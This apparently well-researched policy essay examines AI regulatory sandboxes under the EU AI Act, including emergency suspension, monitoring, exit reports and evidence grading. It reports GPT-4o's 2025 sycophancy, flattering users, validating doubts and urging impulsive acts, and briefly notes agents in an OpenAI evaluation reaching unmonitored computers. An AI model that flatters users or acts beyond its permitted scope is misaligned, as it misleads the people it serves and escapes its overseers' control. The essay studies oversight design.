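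Article 57(11) requires sandbox participants to mitigate any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, and must tell the AI Office. Officials can therefore act on a risk before anyone is hurt. The article doesn't say how large a risk must be to count as "significant", so a sandbox plan would have to.

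In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), the Irish law professor Deirdre Ahern finds the power to stop a trial justified but expects it to deter some firms, because applicants know that regulators may not like what they find. Losing those firms is acceptable, since a firm that stays away because officials could stop its trial is probably not the best candidate for one.

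The American crash order and the AI Act also differ in what a company must judge. Under the crash order, the company only has to establish that the automation was on. Under the AI Act, someone has to conclude that the system *led to* the harm. That is easy if a machine crushes a hand, but much harder if a volunteer has a breakdown after three months of late-night conversations with an assistant. In the second case, the company may sincerely conclude that it has nothing to report.

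### When the harm is a conversation

Often nobody reports a harmful conversation, because it leaves no visible damage, it usually involves nobody but the user, and the user may be pleased with the answer that hurts them.

Misuse can also look like ordinary use. Suppose a volunteer asks the assistant every morning for a friendly note to a former partner. Forty such notes may be harassment, even though each is harmless by itself. In 2024 Anthropic described a similar case, in which a network of accounts mass-produced spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, and staff found the network only by comparing activity across accounts. An agent can also cause trouble on computers that its developer doesn't monitor, such as those that agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached in July 2026.

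The best-documented failure to catch this sort of harm began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

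In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update combined several changes, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

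The update passed through several checks before its release:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required before a release measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users liked it.

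OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the good numbers. It went with the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release reached everyone on Friday, 25 April. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The faulty update was in use for about five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

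A larger live test would probably not have helped, because sycophancy was common enough to show up in a small one. The test users were presumably getting flattering answers all along, and they liked them. OpenAI measured their approval after training the model partly on approval, so the test repeated the mistake made in training. More users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong result. The useful warning came from a few people with a vague feeling that something was off, and the company had no rule for how much weight to give it.

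OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to add a phase in which volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback. A regulator could ask for the same in a trial plan. The plan should at least include a measure of harm that doesn't depend on user satisfaction.

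Switching back worked well because OpenAI still had the old version and could restore it in a day, but no rollback could help people who had already acted on the bad advice.

### A product that changes during the trial

By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, a 26-week trial would include two or three. If the last update came at the end of week 24, only the final two weeks of data, 4,000 of the 52,000 user-weeks, would come from the system the company wanted to release.

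A new model is the most obvious kind of change, but not the only one. OpenAI's Sunday-night repair changed how ChatGPT behaved without changing the model, and a new tool can change what an agent does as much as a new model can.

Vehicle regulators mostly control the conditions in which a car may drive and let the maker improve the software within them. In California, a tester must be able to identify the software version in every car, and a manufacturer with a deployment permit needs approval before it extends the permitted roads or speeds. Regulators controlled Cruise's software more closely only after its crash. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software, as Newsday reported, and the consent order required it to summarize every material update for NHTSA every 90 days. The DMV went furthest, requiring evidence that the changes worked before it would consider restoring the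 permits.

Reporting updates afterwards is acceptable for a car, because its job stays the same and people can compare its crashes before and after, but a general-purpose assistant has no fixed job. A regulator also cannot rely on the developer to say which updates matter. OpenAI did not announce its April update because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

The comparison suggests applying the DMV's condition for restoring a permit to every update. An updated assistant should count as a new system, and evidence about the old version should carry over only where the company has shown that the two behave alike. The company would keep the model, instructions and tools fixed by default. Before any update, it would replay earlier requests on both versions in the isolated test environment, then try the new version with a small group of users. It would report all results by version. Changes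 that only remove an ability or close a security hole would go ahead at once, and the company would report them the next day.

Freezing a product for months makes the trial artificial, because real products change in that time. This is a reason to include at least one planned update. The trial would then show whether the company's checks can catch a bad update, which may matter more in the long run than how any single version behaved. The freeze will also be incomplete, because websites can change at any time.

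### Whether regulators can watch at all

Enforcing these rules requires an authority with enough skilled staff. Ahern doubts that EU countries will find this easy. Sandbox staff must understand the technology, the AI Act and fundamental rights well enough to apply that knowledge to a complicated product. They also have to coordinate with the authorities for data protection, consumer protection and other fields. Fintech sandboxes have been extremely demanding to run, even though they cover a much narrower range of products. Ahern also worries that providers will look for the least strict sandbox.

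Few countries have got that far. In April 2026 the European Parliament's research service published a briefing by Tristan Marcelin, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, which repeats a count that Ahern made in 2025. Only Spain had a working sandbox. Five countries were building one, four had announced that they would, and 16 had published no plans, which leaves one of the 27 unaccounted for. The number was still one in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*

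Spain's experience is encouraging but limited. Spain received 44 applications and chose 12 projects, all of them high-risk systems, such as a credit-rating tool and software that transcribes emergency communications. Tools like these do one task, so an official can learn to recognize their mistakes.

Watching an assistant takes far more labour. If each of the 2,000 volunteers makes 20 requests a week, reviewing each request for one minute would take 667 hours a week, or about 17 full-time staff. No authority will assign that many, so staff will have to rely on software to select which requests they read, and the company will normally supply that software. The Cruise case had the same weakness, because the regulator saw what the company chose to show. Giving officials direct access to the raw log and letting them draw their own random sample would remove much of that dependence at modest cost.

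Every additional person who reads the trial's logs reduces privacy. The log of an email assistant contains medical worries, quarrels and salary details, many of them about people who never joined the trial. Volunteers who know that strangers may read their conversations will probably hold back, and those in distress may have the most reason to. The trial would then record less of what it is meant to find. Giving the authority a copy of the log also increases the risk of a leak.

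Anthropic found a spam network on its platform with Clio, a tool that uses a model to summarise and group conversations so that staff see patterns instead of individual messages. This protects privacy fairly well and works for detecting coordinated misuse. But it can't help a volunteer who is becoming ill, because somebody has to know who the volunteer is. Staff therefore need to read some conversations, limited to those that software has flagged and a small random sample, and volunteers should know this before they enrol.

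In the invented trial, the company and the regulator each name a duty officer, and either officer can suspend every account without asking the other. They must suspend the accounts if a volunteer or outsider suffers serious harm that the assistant may have contributed to, if any message gets past the limits on recipients, or if more than 2% of the outsiders contacted in a week complain. The company reports such events within 24 hours, whether or not it thinks the assistant was at fault, and the regulator can read the raw log directly. Two trained reviewers read flagged conversations and a random 1% of the rest, with outsiders' names removed where possible. A suspension cancels unsent messages and gives each volunteer a list of unfinished tasks, so that nobody loses an appointment halfway through a change. The company practises a suspension before the first volunteer enrols and again every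 month. It plans one update, in week 10, and gives it to 200 volunteers for two weeks before the others get it.

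## Leaving the sandbox

Even if the company behind the invented assistant never needs an emergency stop, its trial will end, and how it ends determines what the company may do with the assistant afterwards. The four main outcomes are full approval, extension, withdrawal and a permanent change in the law.

| Exit | Who decides | What happens to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | The regulator, if the product needs a licence; otherwise the company | It goes on sale under the ordinary rules |
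| Extension | The regulator and the company together, or the company alone after giving notice | The trial continues within its limits |
| Withdrawal | The company, or the regulator in a forced suspension | Users lose access |
| Change in the law | A legislature or a rule-making authority | The product becomes lawful for every firm, including those that never joined the trial |

In finance, a firm needs a licence, which an official grants or refuses. An assistant that books appointments needs no licence in most countries, so if its trial goes well, the company starts selling it, possibly without formal approval from the regulator.

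A change in the law is the slowest way out of a sandbox and has the widest effect. The Philippine central bank supervised electronic money for five years before it wrote general rules in 2009. By then it had seen real providers handle real customers, which is about the best basis a regulator can have for a rule. A legislature that acts on a single 26-week trial has far less evidence, and it applies a result from 2,000 people to the whole country. Divissenko's hope that national sandboxes will simplify European rules therefore depends on many trials reaching similar results.

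### How fintech firms leave

The FCA's 2017 review of its sandbox gives the best-known results. The first cohort attracted 69 applications, from which the FCA accepted 24 firms, and 18 of those tested. About 90% of the firms that finished, roughly 16, went on towards a wider launch. Most firms that had tested under a restricted licence later obtained a full one. The second cohort attracted 77 more applications, and 41 firms tested across the two cohorts. Since August 2021 the FCA has taken applications all year round, so it no longer has cohorts to compare.

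The 16 launches are a high share of the 18 tests but under a quarter of the 69 applications. Neither rate measures safety, because a firm launches when it expects to make money and the regulator doesn't object. The FCA also picked firms that looked ready, so many of them might have launched without a sandbox.

The FCA required every firm to have an exit plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. For a savings product, the plan mainly has to return the money. Loans are harder to wind down because the customer still owes money after the test. Arizona's fintech law requires a participant with continuing duties, such as servicing a loan, to keep performing them after it leaves or arrange for someone else to do so.

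Most of the 73 fintech sandboxes that the World Bank reviewed in 2020 gave firms between three months and two years to test, and more than two-thirds allowed at least a year. A payment firm can learn a lot in that time because its customers' complaints and losses usually appear within weeks, but emotional dependence on an AI assistant may take longer to develop than the test lasts.

### From test permit to deployment permit

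In California, a manufacturer of self-driving cars needs a deployment permit to leave the testing stage. The April 2026 rules require 50,000 test miles for an ordinary car. The manufacturer must also define the car's operational design domain, certify that the car can't drive itself outside that domain, certify that it meets federal safety standards or has an exemption, and give the DMV evidence from its testing.

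Meeting the 50,000-mile requirement proves little about deaths. On average, American drivers cover more than 90 million miles for each person killed, over 1,800 times that distance. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a particular kind of accident shows only that it happens less than about once every 17,000 miles. Still, 50,000 miles is enough to expose a car that regularly hits parked vehicles.

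The decision therefore rests mostly on the manufacturer's other evidence and on what the permit still forbids. The manufacturer gains paying customers, but most of the restrictions remain because the car must still stay inside its operational design domain.

An AI company that leaves a sandbox usually has no equivalent of a robotaxi's geofence around the released product. The caps on users and recipients end when the trial does, unless the company keeps them voluntarily. Without them, the step from trial to release is much larger than it is for a robotaxi company.

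### The EU's written proof and exit report

Under Article 57(7) of the AI Act, in the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*, the authority writes an exit report at the end of a sandbox project on the activities, their results and the lessons from them. If the company asks, the authority also issues written proof listing the activities the company successfully carried out. The company may use both documents to help show that it complies with the Act.

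Market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and notified bodies, independent organisations that check certain high-risk products beforehand, must take these documents "positively into account". The aim is to speed up the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, but only "to a reasonable extent", which the Act doesn't define.

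Neither document certifies the product. According to the preamble to the implementing regulation of November 2026, in Europalov's copy, leaving a sandbox does not count as approval to place a system on the market and gives no presumption of conformity. A company gets that presumption by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has formally recognised. Authorities must then presume that its product meets the requirements those standards cover. A company with only an exit report still has to demonstrate compliance itself.

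This caution is reasonable because the authority supervised only the activities in the plan, and the company may have changed the system since. The authority also advised the company throughout, so by issuing a certificate it would partly be judging its own advice.

Sandbox documents such as the exit report may carry more weight than the preamble to the July amendments gives them. The preamble, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), acknowledges that late standards have made compliance harder than expected. Few customers will read the preamble, and until the standards arrive, an exit report may be the most official document a start-up can show them.

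The exit report can speed up a conformity assessment, but only high-risk systems need one, so the assistant gets little formal benefit from the report. It could still help the company if a market surveillance authority later investigated the product.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a December draft, describes the documents in more detail. Under the draft, the authority delivers the exit report within two months. The report records any serious incidents, the legal requirements that the authority evaluated, and how it resolved the main regulatory questions. Neither document has the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, the provider's own formal statement that its product complies. The adopted preamble keeps the draft's position on approval, but the final articles may differ from the draft's in some details.

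An exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. A company can refuse to publish an embarrassing result, which would make the published results look better than the full set. This matters most for rare harms, because pooling results is one of the few ways to detect them. Suppose ten trials of assistants built on the same model each had 2,000 users and found no harm. If the users and safeguards were similar enough to combine, pooling the trials would lower the upper bound on the rate of harm from one person in 667 to about one in 6,700. That figure would be badly misleading if two other trials that found harm stayed private.

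Two other rules reduce the problem. Authorities must report every year on their sandboxes and any incidents in them, and publish the reports or abstracts of them. The European Commission's draft also let an authority publish non-confidential key findings without the company's consent. A better rule would require every exit report to give at least the number of users, the serious incidents and the reason the trial ended, which would reveal few trade secrets.

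Outside a sandbox, the Act limits trials to six months, though the provider can decide to extend them to at most a year if it notifies the authority and explains why. The Act sets no fixed length for trials inside a sandbox. The draft let the company and the authority agree, up to 30 days before a project's planned end, to extend it if they could justify doing so, and did not limit the number of extensions. A one-year maximum would exclude some useful research, such as SmartSantander, a Spanish smart-city testbed that ran for four years.

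### A claim is as strong as its weakest support

Whatever the documents are worth legally, somebody has to decide what the trial's evidence supports. Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule for this. They grade each kind of evidence for a particular claim as Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent. An unclear grade counts as Absent. The claim can then be no stronger than the lowest grade among the kinds of evidence it cannot do without:

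L(D) = min e(d), for every d in Rel(D)

Here D is the claim, and Rel(D) is the set of evidence types whose failure would by itself defeat the claim. e(d) is the grade of evidence type d, and L(D) is the highest grade the claim may have.

Their example of agents tested on copies of web applications shows how the rule works. The record of what the agents did is rated Strong. The evidence on hostile instructions and the evidence on how consequences carry over to the real world are both rated Weak. Evidence that the agents' permissions would contain them on real accounts is Absent, so the claim of safety on real accounts is also rated Absent. Thousands more tests on the copies, or better tests against hostile instructions, would not raise that rating, because they would not show whether the permissions contain the agents on real accounts.

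The table applies the rule to the invented assistant, assuming the trial ended with no serious harm and few complaints. The grades are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably raise or lower some of them by one step.

| Claim after the trial | Weakest necessary evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded incidents and complaints are an accurate account of the trial | The log, which the regulator could read and sample directly | Strong |
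| The assistant cannot write to addresses outside each volunteer's approved list | Deliberate attempts to get round the mail-server filter | Moderate |
| Fewer than one similar user in 667 would suffer a serious harm in 26 weeks | Volunteers' reports, which miss harms that nobody noticed | Moderate |
| The assistant is safe for a million people with the same limits | Attacks by people who would target a popular product | Weak |
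| The assistant is safe without the limits on recipients and actions | Trials without those limits | Absent |

The second claim is stronger than the fourth because it depends on ordinary software, not on the model's good behaviour. Singh and colleagues discuss similar guards for robots. A separate safety device can make a claim independent of the learned controller, but only if the device doesn't rely on the same faulty sensors. The mail-server filter would lose its advantage if it relied on the model to report its recipients. The filter also needs its own tests, since adding a guard doesn't automatically raise a grade.

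One objection is that the rule discards information, since a claim with one Weak support and ten Strong ones gets the same grade as a claim with eleven Weak ones. Singh and colleagues answer this by keeping the full profile of grades and using the minimum only to limit the conclusion. They also point out that the grades are rankings, not probabilities, and that even a full set of Strong grades doesn't prove a system safe.

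A more serious difficulty is deciding which evidence is necessary. The company will be tempted to leave out a type of evidence that got a poor grade. Singh and colleagues forbid this and require any omission to be justified by the hazards, but people can still dispute which hazards to list. For a general-purpose system that list can always be extended, so the claim "the assistant is safe" will nearly always get a poor grade. This is reasonable, because no 26-week trial could establish that claim. The company can instead make a narrower claim and state its limits in the same sentence.

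Under this rule, a dishonest company could not improve its verdict by padding evidence that is already Strong. It would have to hide or inflate every one of the weakest grades. It could do this by omitting failed tests from its exit report, even if every remaining entry were genuine. The regulator should therefore settle the list of claims and required evidence before the trial, when neither side knows which grades will be poor.

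### What nobody can take back

Withdrawal works well for a fintech product because the firm can return the money and close the accounts. But some effects of a general-purpose AI trial will continue after it ends.

The clearest example of something that cannot be recalled once it leaves a sandbox is a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights for public download, and Meta could not retrieve the copies. A trial that distributes weights therefore cannot be reliably ended, even if it starts with only ten participants, whereas a company can quickly end a trial in which users reach the model through its servers.

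Products that other firms have built on a model are less permanent, but they still make it hard to end a trial. If the developer withdraws the model, a clinic's booking system or a school's tutoring tool may stop working, and people who never heard of the trial lose a service. The developer can avoid this by barring participants from building anything that other people depend on, but the trial then produces less evidence about one of the main uses of general-purpose models.

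Data can also persist after a company leaves the sandbox. The company can delete its copies of volunteers' mailboxes, but it cannot delete what outsiders and websites have already received, and it cannot reliably remove what a model has learned from the mail. A ban on training with trial data during the trial is much easier to enforce than removal afterwards.

Users' attachment to a model is harder to plan for. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model that had received the flattering update that spring, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o again on 13 February, explaining that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was still hundreds of thousands of people, and users protested again.

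The users' distress was evidence that they were attached to the model, but it did not prove that the model had harmed them, since people also grieve for discontinued games and cancelled television programmes. The episode does show that withdrawing an AI system can hurt people, perhaps especially those who rely on it most, and that users can press a company to reverse a decision. If a regulator had made the decision, the company might find that pressure convenient.

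The Declaration of Helsinki, one of the codes that van de Poel adapted, calls for sponsors to arrange before a trial how participants who still need a beneficial treatment will get it afterwards. This is only a partial guide for AI sandboxes, because continued access to an assistant could help a volunteer who uses it to manage a disability but make things worse for one who has stopped seeing friends. Advance notice, a gradual reduction in use and a person to talk to would probably suit both better than a sudden stop. Two weeks' notice, as in January 2026, seems short for people who had used a model every day for a year or more.

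### Trials that do not end

A company can avoid leaving the sandbox by never finishing the trial. Google kept the "beta" label on Gmail from 2004 until 2009, by which time many people depended on it for everyday email. The label did little harm, but it lost its meaning. A "preview" label works the same way when a company attracts a mass audience while telling users to expect mistakes.

Repeated renewal has a similar result, but with official permission. California's test permits can be renewed with no final date, and the ten-year waivers in the SANDBOX Act would outlast most software. Each renewal is formally a small decision, but it gets harder to refuse as more people depend on the product. Officials may also prefer an extension to approving the product, which makes them responsible for what follows, or refusing it, which angers users.

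*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the AI Act as "a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning" and considers it less stable for that reason. The sandbox rules give this description some support. Under the European Commission's draft, a system already on the market could enter a sandbox if it was going to undergo substantial modification. On that wording, a company that replaces its model twice a year could apply repeatedly. This would be useful if each trial examined a new question, but otherwise it would be a way to stay under lighter supervision.

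Long trials can be useful. Officials in the Philippines used their five years to learn and then wrote rules, whereas a stalled trial is renewed without producing new findings. A regulator could refuse any extension unless the company names a question the trial has not yet answered and explains how more time would answer it.

A fixed end date is the simplest remedy, because it forces a decision while the group of users is still small. But the date may fall just before an important result. Allowing one short extension for a stated reason deals with most such cases.

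When a sandbox returns firms to the full rules automatically, a firm's exemption ends unless someone acts to extend it. At least 30 days before its 24-month test ends, a firm in Arizona's fintech sandbox must tell the attorney general that it will wind down, or ask for more time to obtain a licence. If it does neither, the test ends and it must stop offering the product at once. Because delay hurts the firm, officials do not have to choose between confronting it and renewing the test again.

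The return of the ordinary rules at the end of a trial has less effect where the sandbox relaxed few of them, as in the EU. An assistant that kept running there after its trial would count as placed on the market, but few duties apply to an ordinary chatbot under EU rules. Their return alone would change little about such a service, so the end date has to cut off access to it.

Funded wind-down covers companies that run out of money or lose interest. Before the trial, the company sets aside enough money to close the service properly, in an account it can't use for anything else. If closing each of 2,000 user accounts took an hour of staff time, the work would occupy one person for more than a year. A failed start-up will not do that work unless somebody has already paid for it. The requirement makes joining more expensive, which matters for small firms, though a low user cap keeps the sum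 modest.

In the invented trial, the plan allows no extension, and the mail server cuts off every account at the end of week 26. From week 25 the assistant may only finish existing tasks, and each volunteer gets a list of anything left undone. Before enrolment, the company deposits €200,000 to pay for the closure and three months of support for volunteers who miss the assistant. It deletes its copies of their mail within 30 days, except incident records the regulator needs, and may not train models on any of it. The company also agrees to publish the exit report, which must include the five claims with their grades. It may quote a claim only with its grade and may not describe the assistant as approved. A further trial needs a new application that addresses a question this one left open.
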